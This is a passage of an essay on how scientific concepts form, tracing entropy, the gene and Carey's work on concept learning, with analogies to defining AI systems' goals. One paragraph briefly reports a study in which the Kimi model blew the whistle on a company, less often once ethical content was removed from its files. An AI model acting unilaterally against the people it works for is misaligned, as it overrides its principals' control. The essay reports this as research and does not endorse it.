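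S is the sum of the disgregation and a similar quantity for the heat in the body, but nobody has to separate the two. Disgregation soon dropped out of physics, according to Pellegrino and colleagues mainly because nobody could measure it, since it belonged to a picture of matter that later models replaced. They quote the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's joke that we know how much energy enters and leaves a body, but only Clausius and his fellow theorist Rankine claimed to know "what disguise it assumes when in the privacy of bodies". They also report a suggestion that Clausius left disgregation out of the second edition of his book because it had led him to a wrong result about specific heats.

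Pellegrino and colleagues nevertheless consider disgregation a necessary step toward the second law for changes that aren't cycles. This is plausible as history, since Clausius stated the law in terms of disgregation three years before he defined entropy. It is less convincing as logic, because the existence of S follows from the 1854 rule. To handle irreversible changes in the 1865 paper, Clausius imagined returning the body reversibly to its initial state, which completes a cycle, so the 1854 rule applies. Entropy could therefore be defined mathematically without disgregation, even if Clausius needed the picture of scattering particles to arrive at it.

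### What energy does not record

Suppose that 1,000 joules of heat pass directly from a body at 400 K to a body at 300 K, and that both bodies are so large that their temperatures hardly change. The change in energy is

−1,000 + 1,000 = 0 joules

and the change in entropy is

−1,000/400 + 1,000/300 = −2.5 + 3.33 = +0.83 joules per kelvin

Heat flowing directly from hot to cold isn't reversible, so we can't apply the definition to that flow. But each body ends up in the same state it would have reached by exchanging the heat reversibly with something at its own temperature, so we can calculate its change in entropy from the reversible exchange.

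Something has changed, because the heat won't go back by itself, but none of the older quantities shows it. The total energy and total heat are the same, and the two temperatures have barely moved. The equivalence value of 1854 is 0.83, but it describes a process, whereas entropy is a property of the bodies. A physicist who saw only the beginning and the end could therefore still calculate the entropy difference of 0.83.

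Thomson had come close in 1852, in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*. He wrote that when heat passes to a colder body in any way except through a perfect engine, there is an "absolute waste of mechanical energy available to man". A perfect engine running between our two bodies could have turned 250 of the 1,000 joules into work. Once the heat has flowed across without an engine, that work can no longer be obtained, although the energy still exists.

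The increase in entropy is a different quantity from this waste. Maxwell explains in *Theory of Heat* (fourth edition, 1875) that the energy wasted also depends on the temperature at which everything finally settles. If the surroundings are at 300 K, our example wastes 250 joules. If they are at 250 K, it wastes only 208 joules, because an engine could still get some work out of the heat in the cooler body. The entropy increases by 0.83 joules per kelvin in both cases. Maxwell therefore considered the growth of entropy much easier to calculate than the waste of energy.

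### A good name that misled people

Clausius first thought of calling S the "transformational content" of a body. He decided that names for important quantities should come from ancient languages, so that every modern language could adopt them unchanged, and he made "entropy" from the Greek *tropē*, a transformation. He deliberately made it resemble "energy" because he thought the two quantities were closely related in physical meaning. At the end of the 1865 paper, he used both words to state the two laws for the whole universe, that its energy is constant and its entropy tends toward a maximum.

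Within three years the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait was using "entropy" to mean nearly the opposite of what Clausius meant. Tait wanted a term for the energy in a system that is still available for work. He thought "entropy" was an excellent word that Clausius had applied to the wrong thing, so he used it for available energy in his 1868 textbook and wrote that the entropy of the universe tends to zero. Maxwell also got it wrong in the early editions of his book. He wrote that Clausius had meant the part of the energy that can't be converted into work, and then used the word for the part that can. In a footnote to the 1875 edition, he admitted to having introduced "great confusion into the language of thermodynamics" and returned to Clausius's definition.

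The resemblance to "energy" may have encouraged the mistake, since both men took entropy to be an amount of energy. The formula rules that out, because energy divided by temperature isn't energy, just as miles divided by hours aren't miles. Anyone unsure what Clausius meant could work through an example and get a positive answer in joules per kelvin. Chemists who disagreed about phlogiston had no such formula, which is partly why they could each mean something different by it for decades. Rankine had also been using a quantity he called the "thermodynamic function", which Maxwell identified as entropy. By comparing equations, Maxwell could tell that Rankine's term and Clausius's "entropy" meant the same quantity, and that Tait was using "entropy" for a different one.

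### Counting arrangements

Clausius's definition doesn't explain what entropy is made of. In the 1870s the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an answer based on the motion of molecules. A gas looks the same to us under a vast number of different arrangements of its molecules. If W is the number of arrangements that fit what we can observe, then in modern notation

S = k ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is a very small constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Entropy increases because there are far more ways for molecules to be spread out than bunched up, so molecules moving at random almost always end up spread out.

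Feyerabend claimed that entropy in thermodynamics and entropy in this molecular theory are incommensurable concepts, for the same reason he gave for impetus and momentum. Clausius's concept depends on the principle that heat never passes by itself from cold to hot, whereas in the molecular theory it is merely very unlikely to do so. If a box contains ten gas molecules, all of them will be in the left half about once in every 1,024 observations. The gas will then have squeezed itself into half its volume, which the strict law forbids. For a mole of gas, the chance is 1/2 raised to the power of 6 × 10²³, so nobody will ever see it happen.

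The usual reply is that physicists can connect the two concepts perfectly well. Take the gas that rushes into an empty vessel and doubles its volume. To find the change in Clausius's entropy, we imagine the gas expanding slowly against a piston at a constant temperature instead. One mole then absorbs heat equal to RT ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per kelvin. Dividing by T leaves R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. To find the change in Boltzmann's entropy we never mention heat. Each of the N molecules has twice as much room as before, so the number of arrangements doubles N times over, and

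k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2

For one mole, Nk equals R, so the answer is again 5.76, which is also the increase in disgregation that Clausius's 1862 formula gives for the same gas. The American physicist Willard Gibbs, whom Pellegrino and colleagues quote, credited Boltzmann with finding "the precise nature of the functions which Clausius called entropy and disgregation".

Scientists have also learned things by connecting the two concepts that they would not have learned from either alone. In the 1930s chemists measured the entropy of water vapor in Clausius's way, by adding up dQ/T as they warmed ice from near absolute zero until it melted and evaporated. The total was about 3.4 joules per kelvin per mole less than the value they calculated by Boltzmann's method from the properties of the molecules. Linus Pauling explained that the hydrogen atoms in ice can be arranged in many ways, and that some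 of this disorder stays frozen in even at the lowest temperatures, so the sum of dQ/T leaves it out. By counting the possible arrangements, he calculated that the missing entropy should be 3.37 joules per kelvin per mole.

Feyerabend could answer, as he had about mass, that two concepts can give the same numbers and still differ in meaning. He would have a point, because Clausius's entropy matches Boltzmann's exactly only in an imaginary body with infinitely many molecules. But his definition of incommensurability also says that no true empirical statement connects the two concepts, which is hard to maintain when a gap between two measurements of "entropy" revealed the structure of ice. I think he was right that Boltzmann's concept isn't simply Clausius's under another description, but he overestimated how much that matters. Physicists who work with both can say where they agree and roughly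 how much they should differ elsewhere.

### What the definition depended on

Entropy is therefore an example of a new concept built from older ones. Clausius didn't have to translate it from a rival theory, and a reader who knew how to measure heat and temperature could learn it from one equation and a few examples. But a concept can be explicitly definable and still be hard to think of. Clausius took eleven years to get from the ratio to the word, and someone listing the properties of a gas in 1850 would almost certainly have left entropy out, even though they could have stated it in existing terms.

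Physicists also had to change their minds about heat before they could use it to define entropy. If heat were indestructible, as Carnot believed, a perfect engine that took in 1,000 joules at 400 K would have to give out 1,000 at 300 K. Q/T would then grow by 0.83 on every cycle, so it could not measure a property of the engine. In Joule's account, heat can be converted into work, so the engine turns 250 joules into work and gives out 750. Q/T is then 1,000/400 for the heat taken in and 750/300 for the heat given out, and both equal 2.5. Entropy therefore passes through a perfect engine undiminished, as Carnot thought heat did.

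They could do that without losing their measurements. Maxwell describes the thermometer as the first step in the science of heat and the measurement of quantities of heat as the second. The relations among such quantities, including entropy, came third. Touch would have been a poor basis for this science. If we hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Even a thermometer with an arbitrary scale is a great improvement, although it only shows which of two things is hotter, not whether one temperature difference is larger than another.

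Researchers who study the goals of AI systems don't yet have measures as good as that crude thermometer. Two thermometers left in the same water agree about whether it is warmer than the air, but two measures of a language model's goals may not agree at all, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they compared choices with effort. Researchers can combine such measurements in a formula and name the result, but the formula won't settle disputes as Clausius's did until they know what they are measuring.

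A changing measurement isn't a problem in itself. A gas has a different entropy when it is hot, and a model may well have different preferences when it plays a different character. But the temperature and volume of a fixed amount of gas determine its entropy, however the gas reached that state. For a language model, the only list of quantities known to fully determine its preferences is all of its internal numbers plus all of the text it has been given, which is like describing a gas by listing every molecule. Defining the model's goal the way Clausius defined entropy would require a much shorter list.

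## How the word gene came before knowledge of genes

When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, nobody knew what genes were made of or how they worked. He could not define the word as Clausius had defined entropy, with an equation whose other terms physicists could already measure, so he offered it as a placeholder for whatever produced the effects that breeders saw. Chemists eventually dropped "phlogiston", another placeholder, but biologists have kept "gene" while changing their minds several times about what it names.

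### Mendel's peas

The evidence for genes is older than the word. In the 1850s the monk Gregor Mendel began crossing varieties of pea in his monastery garden in Brno. *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866) reports that crossing a round-seeded variety with a wrinkled one gave hybrid seeds that were all round. Mendel grew 253 plants from these seeds and let them fertilize themselves. They produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1, which is close to 3 to 1. He found ratios between about 2.8 and 3.2 to 1 for six other pairs of traits, such as yellow and green seeds or long and short stems.

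Wrinkling had disappeared for a generation and returned unchanged, so whatever caused it had not blended with whatever caused roundness. Mendel then grew 565 plants from the round seeds. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds, while 372 produced both kinds, again at about 3 to 1. So about a third of the round seeds bred true, and the rest were hybrids like their parents. The 3 to 1 ratio was really 1 true-breeding round seed to 2 hybrids to 1 wrinkled seed, with the first two kinds looking the same.

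Paired elements explain both ratios. Suppose every plant has two elements that affect seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. Suppose also that a single A, the element for round seeds, makes a seed round even when paired with a, the element for wrinkled seeds. Half of a hybrid's egg cells and half of its pollen then carry A, and the rest carry a.

| | Pollen with A | Pollen with a |
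|---|---|---|
| Egg with A | AA, round | Aa, round |
| Egg with a | Aa, round | aa, wrinkled |

The four combinations are equally likely, so three in four seeds are round, and a third of those are AA and breed true.

This account also predicts the results of crosses that Mendel had not used to develop it. Crossing a hybrid with a pure wrinkled plant should produce round seeds half the time. Mendel fertilized hybrids with pollen from wrinkled plants and got 57 round seeds and 53 wrinkled ones.

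Historians disagree about whether Mendel thought of elements in pairs. He wrote the series as A + 2Aa + a, with one letter for a plant that breeds true, where a modern geneticist would write two. Müller-Wille and Hall, who translated Mendel's paper, report the historian Robert Olby's argument that Mendel never believed in pairs of discrete particles. Ellis and van Dijk (2023), in *Mendel's terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics*, reply that the letters in Mendel's notation recorded which kinds of egg and pollen cells a plant could produce. A plant that breeds true produces only one kind, so it needs only one letter. Ellis and van Dijk agree that Mendel didn't say what the elements were made of, where they were, or how many there were.

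Mendel didn't need to know what made two kinds of egg or pollen cell differ. His ratios follow as long as hybrids produce both kinds in equal numbers. The statistician R. A. Fisher argued in 1936 that some of Mendel's numbers fit the expected ratios too closely to be believable, but by then the evidence for the pattern no longer depended on them, because several botanists had independently found similar results by 1900.

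### What Johannsen left out

Biologists in 1909 already had several names for units of heredity, and most of these names came with a theory. Charles Darwin had proposed that cells all over the body give off "gemmules", which collect in the reproductive organs. Hugo de Vries, one of the botanists who confirmed Mendel's results, had suggested in 1889 that such particles stay inside a cell and its descendants. He called them "pangens", after Darwin's theory of pangenesis. August Weismann thought that particles in the reproductive cells represented separate parts of the body.

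Johannsen wanted a word that didn't commit anyone to any of this. He proposed to shorten "pangen" and "simply say gen" (quoted in Liu, 2026, *100 years of the theory of the gene*). He wrote that the new word was "completely free from any hypothesis" (translation quoted in *Queer Genes*). It expressed only the evident fact that something in the reproductive cells specifies many of an organism's characteristics.

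That was a slight exaggeration, because the word assumed nothing about what genes are but did imply a hypothesis about how they behave. In the same sentence, Johannsen described the determining conditions as separate and therefore independent, and within two years the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan had found characters that weren't inherited independently.

In *Some Remarks About Units in Heredity* (1923), Johannsen admitted that he had at first been "somewhat possessed with the antiquated morphological spirit" of his predecessors. He meant the habit of dividing an organism into parts and looking for something in the egg that stood for each one, as if a child inherited a father's nose and a mother's eyes as separate items. He now insisted that his terms had "absolutely nothing to do with" de Vries's pangens.

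He also rejected the idea that each gene is responsible for one trait. In stocks, a garden flower, a plant needs two particular genes to have colored petals, and those two plus a third to have hairy leaves. None of the three has an obvious effect by itself, so none of them is the gene for hairiness. He was reluctant even to call genes particles, and preferred to think of them as local chemical conditions in or on the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus.

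Johannsen wrote that geneticists had "only seen Differences." A ratio of 3 to 1 shows that the parents differed at one point, but it doesn't show that round peas contain a unit of roundness. If two cars are identical except that one has a blown fuse, the fuse explains why only the other one starts, but that doesn't make it a unit of starting. Johannsen suspected that much of heredity couldn't be divided into genes at all. He wrote that Morgan's fruit flies would still be fruit flies even if they lost every good gene that breeders knew of.

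Johannsen called Weismann's categories "incommensurable" with his own about forty years before Kuhn and Feyerabend made the word famous. Weismann had drawn a sharp line between the hereditary material in the reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Johannsen distinguished the genotype, the hereditary constitution present in every cell, from the phenotype, the features an organism develops as its genotype reacts to its surroundings. The two distinctions don't match, but Johannsen could explain why in a few ordinary sentences.

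The Carlsberg Foundation's *The invention of the gene* calls Johannsen's word "a fruitful scientific neologism". Darwin's "gemmule" and de Vries's "pangen" are now known mostly to historians. "Gene" probably lasted partly because it assumed so little, but it also had better timing. Darwin and de Vries coined their words before biologists took notice of Mendel's ratios, whereas by 1909 anyone could find out what Johannsen meant by crossing two plants and counting the offspring.

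### Genes as places on chromosomes

Morgan at first doubted that chromosomes had anything to do with Mendel's ratios. He changed his mind after he and his students began breeding fruit flies in 1909. They found several mutations, such as one for white eyes, that flies inherited along with whatever determined their sex. Characters controlled by two independent genes should stay together in half of the offspring, and characters controlled by a single gene should stay together in all of them. The characters Morgan studied stayed together in more than half of the offspring but not in all.

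He explained this by supposing that genes lie in a row along a chromosome, and that paired chromosomes swap segments when reproductive cells form. He called the swapping "crossing-over". The farther apart two genes are, the more often a swap separates them, so the rate of separation measures the distance between them.

Breeders could test this assumption. Suppose crossing-over separates genes A and B in 3% of offspring, and B and C in 5%. If the genes lie in a line, A and C should separate in about 8% of offspring when B is in the middle, and in about 2% when A is. In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of six genes this way. The team eventually found that the fly's genes fell into four linked groups, matching its four pairs of chromosomes.

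"Gene" now had a more definite meaning: a place on a chromosome where a change makes a difference to the organism. Biologists could still only guess what was at that place. According to Liu, Morgan suggested in 1926 that a gene was probably a particle of protein. Experiments published in 1944 showed that the hereditary material was DNA, not protein, but nobody had to redraw the chromosome maps. In his Nobel lecture, Morgan said it made no difference to his experiments whether the gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

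People with opposing theories could also use the word to argue about the same thing. The English biologist William Bateson rejected Morgan's chromosome theory and thought that a recessive character such as wrinkling appears when a factor is missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, the philosopher Richard Burian points out that Bateson and Morgan's group could still have a real debate, which makes sense only if both were talking about genes. Like Priestley and Lavoisier, the two sides shared procedures, so each could repeat the other's crosses and count the results.

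The success of the concept may have held back other research. *Beyond Mendel* argues that an emphasis on discrete units largely displaced an older line of research, founded by Francis Galton, on continuously varying characters such as height. The displacement was at most partial, because from about 1910 geneticists showed that many genes with small effects can add up to continuous variation. In the 1920s and 1930s, they combined this idea with the statistics that Galton's followers had developed.

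### Benzer takes the unit apart

In *Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene*, Portin (2002) describes the gene of Morgan's time as the smallest unit that could be inherited, separated by crossing-over, or changed by mutation, and also the smallest that could have its own function. Geneticists had no evidence that these were four different units, so they used one word for all of them.

The first such evidence came around 1940, when researchers found pairs of fruit fly mutations that seemed to affect the same gene but that crossing-over occasionally separated. In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer studied this in a virus that infects bacteria. The virus multiplies so fast that he could detect extremely rare events, and he mapped hundreds of mutations within one small region.

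Benzer used a comparison called the cis-trans test to find out whether two mutations damage the same functional unit. The researcher puts one mutation on each of two copies of the hereditary material in the same cell. If the cell works normally, the mutations are in different units. If it doesn't, they are probably in the same one. Similarly, a cook with two damaged copies of a cookbook can still make soup and bread if the soup recipe is spoiled in one and the bread recipe in the other, but can't make soup if that recipe is spoiled in both, even on different lines. As a check, the researcher also puts both mutations on one copy and leaves the other intact. The cell should then work whether or not the mutations are in the same unit.

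Benzer called the unit found by this test a cistron. He called the smallest unit that crossing-over can separate a recon, and the smallest unit whose change can produce a mutation a muton. Other researchers later showed that a recon and a muton are each one pair of DNA's chemical letters, while a cistron is typically hundreds or thousands of pairs long. The classical concept of the gene had therefore covered units of very different sizes.

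Biologists accepted Benzer's findings but mostly not his vocabulary. Of his terms, only "cistron" caught on to some extent, and people generally kept using "gene" for the unit of function.

### The molecular gene and its exceptions

By the 1960s biologists seemed to have worked out what Johannsen's placeholder word "gene" referred to. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum had shown with bread mold that a mutation in one gene could disable one enzyme. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and by 1967 researchers knew which triplets of DNA letters correspond to which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A gene appeared to be a stretch of DNA whose sequence determines the order of amino acids in one protein chain. The cell copies the stretch into RNA, a similar molecule, and uses the copy to build the protein.

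A difficulty arose even before researchers had finished working out the genetic code. François Jacob and Jacques Monod studied how bacteria switch on the genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk. They found that a protein called a repressor blocks these genes by attaching to a nearby piece of DNA, the operator. Lactose stops the repressor from attaching. A mutation in the operator can change how the bacteria behave, and their descendants inherit the change. By Mendel's and Morgan's standards there is a gene at that spot, but the operator doesn't code for a protein.

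In 1977 researchers discovered split genes, which turned out to be the rule in plants and animals. The cell copies the whole stretch of DNA into RNA, then cuts out some segments and splices the rest together. It can often do this in more than one way, so one stretch of DNA can produce several proteins. Sometimes a cell even splices together RNA copied from different chromosomes.

Other findings undermined other parts of the definition. Some genes overlap and share DNA letters. Some pieces of DNA move around the chromosomes, so they have no fixed place on a map. Many stretches produce RNA that does a job itself without being turned into protein. Portin concludes that none of the older criteria strictly holds, and that biologists are left with "a rather abstract, open and general concept of the gene", even though they know far more about the hereditary material than before.

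In 2007, researchers in ENCODE, a project to catalog the working parts of the human genome, proposed defining a gene as all the DNA that codes for a group of related products, which may partly overlap. For example, if a cell makes one protein from segments 1, 2 and 4 of a stretch of DNA, and a related protein from segments 1, 3 and 4, the gene consists of all four segments. This definition leaves out regulatory sequences such as the operator, so it still doesn't cover everything that a plant breeder would call a gene.

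### One concept or several

Philosophers disagree about what happened to the concept. Kitcher, who argued that the reference of "dephlogisticated air" could change from one use to the next, made a similar proposal for "gene" in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a scientific term has a "reference potential", the set of ways in which speakers can fix what it refers to. They can define it, rely on experts whose use of the word goes back to its original samples, or use it for something in an experiment they are running. On this view, biologists dropped the ways that failed and added better ones, so the reference of "gene" changed for the better. In 1992, however, Kitcher wrote that a gene is "anything a competent biologist chooses to call a gene", which suggests that even after these improvements the word didn't refer to a single kind of thing.

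Kenneth Waters finds more unity in the gene concept. He argues, as Johannsen had, that classical genetics explained differences between organisms rather than the traits themselves. Molecular biologists can trace such a difference to a difference in DNA, whether in a protein-coding sequence or an operator, so they can explain what Morgan was studying without replacing his concept. Waters also argues that a molecular gene is always a gene for the sequence of some product at some stage of its production, and he thinks many apparent disputes disappear once the product and stage are specified. For example, the gene for the first RNA copy includes the segments that the cell will cut out, but the gene for the finished protein doesn't.

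Others think that biologists have been using one word for several concepts. Lenny Moss distinguishes two. The first is a gene defined by the trait it predicts, such as a gene for blue eyes. It needn't correspond to any particular DNA sequence, because there are many ways to disrupt the production of brown pigment. The second is a gene defined by its DNA sequence, which may supply a product to many tissues and needn't be tied to any one trait. Both concepts are useful, but it is a mistake to merge them and imagine a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for blue eyes. A 2004 study also found that biologists in different fields preferred different concepts of the gene.

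Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille take a more relaxed view. They think "gene" is useful because it is vague. Researchers in a new field can adapt it to their needs and still exchange results with people in other fields. Marcel Weber's study of fruit-fly research gives an example. Biologists looked for mutations that disrupted the layout of the embryo, located them by breeding, and then isolated the DNA. They often found that its product was also active in many other tissues. They began with a gene in Moss's first sense and ended with one in the second, and might have had more trouble connecting the two if they had used unrelated words.

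Moss is right that the concepts differ, but the history supports Rheinberger and Müller-Wille on how much harm this did. The history also fits Kuhn's no-overlap principle badly. An operator can be a gene in the classical sense but not in the molecular one, and a protein-coding sequence that never varies is a gene in the molecular sense, although no breeding experiment could detect it. Neither kind contains the other, yet biologists have been able to use both for decades because they can usually tell from context which one a colleague means. When they can't, as in talk of a gene for intelligence, the shared word causes confusion.

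### A placeholder name for a goal

AI researchers could introduce a name for an unfamiliar goal much as Johannsen introduced "gene", by applying it to whatever makes a system choose one thing over another in a particular set of tests. Wang and colleagues already use a placeholder of this kind, "leisure"-seeking, for a taste in writing prompts that most of their models shared. The pattern it names is repeatable but much less precise than Mendel's. His account predicted that a new cross would give equal numbers of round and wrinkled seeds, while "leisure"-seeking predicts only which prompts a model will tend to prefer. This makes it harder to tell when the name no longer applies.

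Johannsen's warning about differences also applies to AI models. The Kimi model blew the whistle less often when Aditya and Gerson removed the ethical content from the company's files. That content affected the model's behavior, but this doesn't show that the model contains a separate unit of ethical concern, just as the difference between wrinkled and round peas doesn't show that round peas contain a unit of roundness.

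A shared name could help different research groups work together before anyone knows what the named thing is. By the 1930s geneticists could match positions on Morgan's maps, worked out by breeding flies, to chromosome bands visible under a microscope. Similarly, one team could measure a goal by a model's choices while another looked for an internal state that tracked and influenced those choices.

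Researchers could also use one name for several things without realizing it. Geneticists took the gene to be a single unit for some thirty years because their experiments were too coarse to show otherwise. Researchers who coin a name for an AI system's goal would likewise be assuming that the system's choices and effort go together, which Zhou and Ackerman's results call into question for language models. They could still use a loose name, as biologists did, provided they could say which test or internal state they meant whenever the difference mattered.

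## Whether people can learn concepts they could not express

Geneticists filled in Johannsen's placeholder over several decades, which suggests that people can acquire concepts they couldn't have expressed at the start. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that this is impossible for basic concepts. If he was right, we could never understand a goal that we can't describe by combining concepts we already have.

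### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor assumed that we learn a concept by guessing what it is and checking the guess. Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* illustrates this with the invented color word "grue". To learn it, someone has to test the hypothesis that a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue afterward. They can do that only if they already have the concepts of green, blue and a date. The new word saves them time, but it doesn't let them think anything they couldn't think before.

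Most words don't have a neat definition like that. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey breaks Fodor's argument about them into three premises in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014):

- All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
- Learners can form hypotheses only by combining concepts they already have.
- Concepts with simple words, such as "dog", mostly can't be broken down into other concepts.

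Together these claims imply that nobody can learn the concept of a dog, because the hypothesis they would need to test already contains it. Fodor concluded that nearly all such concepts, presumably including that of a kangaroo, are innate.

Carey agrees that "dog" has no definition, but she thinks the other two premises misdescribe learning. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates thousands of miles by the stars. The star that marks north changes over many thousands of years, so buntings probably can't be born knowing it. A nestling registers which part of the night sky the rest turns around and remembers the pattern of stars there. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. They learned this without testing one candidate star against another or building their representation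 of north out of simpler concepts.

People may form some concepts almost as directly. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately think about animals of the same kind as that one. A defender of Fodor could say that the new concept just combines "animal", "same kind" and "that". Carey would answer that this combination doesn't define kangaroos, since the learner may revise any belief about them, even that they are a separate kind. Either way, the learner already had a slot for new kinds of animal. Carey thinks that concepts without such a slot take much longer to learn, through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping.

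### How children learn to count

Counting is Carey's main example of bootstrapping. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) describes two ways that infants keep track of how many things there are. They can keep about three separate objects in mind. For instance, after watching someone put crackers into two buckets, they crawl to the one with more. They can also roughly compare larger quantities, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11. Toddlers then learn words such as "a" and "some", which distinguish one thing from several, but none of these abilities allows a child to think of exactly seven things.

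Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the first few number words and point to one object per word. At this stage the words are placeholders that have a fixed order but no numerical meaning to the child, like the letters of the alphabet.

The child next learns what a few of the number words mean, one at a time. A child who knows only "one" can hand over one toy on request, but treats every other number word as meaning roughly "some". The child learns "two" seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". Carey thinks that for each of these words, the child stores a mental model of a set of that size and applies the word to any set that matches the model.

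The child now knows "three" both as a word in the counting list and as the word for a set of three things. Whenever they count three things, the last word they say is also their word for a set of that size. This leads them to line up the list with the sets and notice that each next word goes with one more thing. They then infer that the same is true of the rest of the words they can recite, so "seven" must mean one more than "six". Children typically make this inference at around three and a half, at least a year and a half after they learned to recite the list.

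The change seems to affect everything children do with number words. A child who can't fetch exactly six toys also can't say how many there are when someone adds one to a set of six, and vice versa. Adults whose language has no list of number words, such as the Pirahã in Brazil, show no sign of representing large numbers exactly. *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey, 2008) describes counting as one of several bootstrapping episodes on the way to the natural numbers. Children discover only after they learn to count that there is no highest number.

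### The charge of circularity

Critics say that bootstrapping presupposes the concept it is supposed to explain. Rips and colleagues (2006) object that what a child has learned so far doesn't determine how the numbers continue. A child who can count to twelve has evidence that fits both the ordinary numbers and a system like the hours on a clock, where one comes after twelve. To rule out the clock system, they argue, the child must already understand "next number" correctly, so bootstrapping can't be how the child learns it.

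Carey replies that she wants to explain why children make this inference, not to show that it is logically justified. She supports her account with an experiment she and Irene Pepperberg did with Alex, an African grey parrot. Alex could already say how many objects were in a set of up to six. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. She never paired these names with seven or eight objects, so as far as Alex knew, "seven" could have meant any number above six. Yet the first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "seven". Shown eight, he said "seven" and at once corrected himself to "eight". He then picked out the right set of blocks 11 times out of 12, without being told whether his answers were correct.

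So a learner can arrive at the right meaning even when the evidence allows many others, and without checking guesses against correct answers. But the experiment doesn't show where the idea of "one more" came from. Alex had spent years with numbers that went up by one, and may already have had the concept that Rips and colleagues say a learner needs.

A computer model published by Piantadosi and colleagues in 2012 learned to count in the way Fodor described. It combined about fifteen built-in operations and concepts, including sets of one, two, three and four, and considered more than 11,000 hypotheses. It learned the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" in the same order as children, and then a general rule for counting. Carey objects that nobody has shown that young children have the logical operations built into the model. She also points out that children know about much besides numbers,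 and that adding this knowledge to the model would produce an unmanageable number of combinations. But she concedes that she would give up her claim that counting extends what children can express if they turn out to have enough logic to construct the numbers.

The philosopher Georges Rey argues that bootstrapping can't create really new concepts. He distinguishes concepts that a person can use now from those they "possess", which include any concept they could eventually come to use. He thinks bootstrapping only makes a possessed concept usable. Carey calls his definition of possession unproblematic but empty, because it implies that every baby who could grow up to study physics already possesses the concept of a quark. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think that bootstrapping is several processes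 rather than one, and that people can also learn such concepts in other ways.

A concept can also be hard to reach even if it only combines older ones. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024), learners save the results of earlier thinking and reuse them as parts of more complicated concepts. The model predicts that people who see the same evidence in a different order will form different concepts. Clausius built up to the concept of entropy in a similar way.

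Whether Carey or Fodor is right therefore matters little for someone trying to work out an AI system's goal. If Fodor is right, we could in principle describe any goal we can understand by combining concepts we already have. But we might not think of the right combination, and our list of possible goals today would leave out any that depend on a concept we could use only after years of learning.

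### Weight, density and the electromagnetic field

Learning to count mostly adds to what children know, but some concepts require them to give up old ones. Many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing at all. According to Carey, they have a single concept of heaviness that runs together weight and density, and adults can't express it in terms of either. A teacher can tell them that density is weight divided by volume,

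D = W/V

but to a child without the separate concepts, this means only that something equals something else divided by something.

The psychologist Carol Smith developed lessons that help students fill in the formula. When students say that a grain of rice weighs 0 grams, the teacher asks how 50 grains can weigh something. Students also work with drawings of equal boxes with dots in them. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. They can see from the drawings how two objects of the same size can have different weights. But many secondary school students never learn to separate weight from density.

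Smith's lessons resemble the philosopher Nancy Nersessian's account of how scientists form new concepts. In her 1992 study of Maxwell, on which Carey draws, she argued that such concepts come from long work with models, using analogies, diagrams and thought experiments. Maxwell was trying to explain how magnets and electric currents affect things at a distance. Michael Faraday had pictured lines of force running through the space around them, like the curves that iron filings form near a magnet. He thought these lines pulled along their length and pushed one another apart sideways. Physicists who followed Newton explained forces as acting between bodies and had no concept of an electromagnetic field, which exists in the space around the bodies and has its own energy.

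In 1861 Maxwell worked out what kind of fluid would push and pull as Faraday's lines did. A spinning column of fluid tends to get shorter and wider, so he imagined space filled with such columns, or vortices, lying along the lines of force. But if two neighboring vortices spin the same way, their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch, so they should rub together and slow down. Engineers who want two gears to turn the same way put a third wheel between them, called an idle wheel. Maxwell drew a layer of small round particles between the vortices to do the same job.

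Maxwell used the particles to represent electric current as well as to prevent friction. If one vortex spins faster than its neighbor, the particles between them get carried along, and he took this movement to be a current. This let him explain why starting a current in one wire produces a brief current in another nearby. He next supposed that the vortices were elastic, so waves could travel through them. The speed he calculated for these waves from electrical measurements was within 2% of the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

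Maxwell didn't believe that space contained tiny idle wheels. In an 1865 paper he obtained his equations without the wheels or the vortices, and later physicists dropped the medium as well. The field was therefore not a Newtonian fluid under another name, even though Maxwell had used one to arrive at it. A long description in the old vocabulary helped him form the new concept but didn't define it.

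Children, like Kuhn's physics students, get their placeholders from people who already know what the words mean. Scientists have to propose their own and test them, as would AI researchers looking for an unfamiliar goal. Carey's account also supports Kuhn's point that a single new word often isn't much use. Number words have an order, and equations connected Maxwell's quantities, but a single word trained by neologism learning has no such relations to other new words.

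### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero's moves

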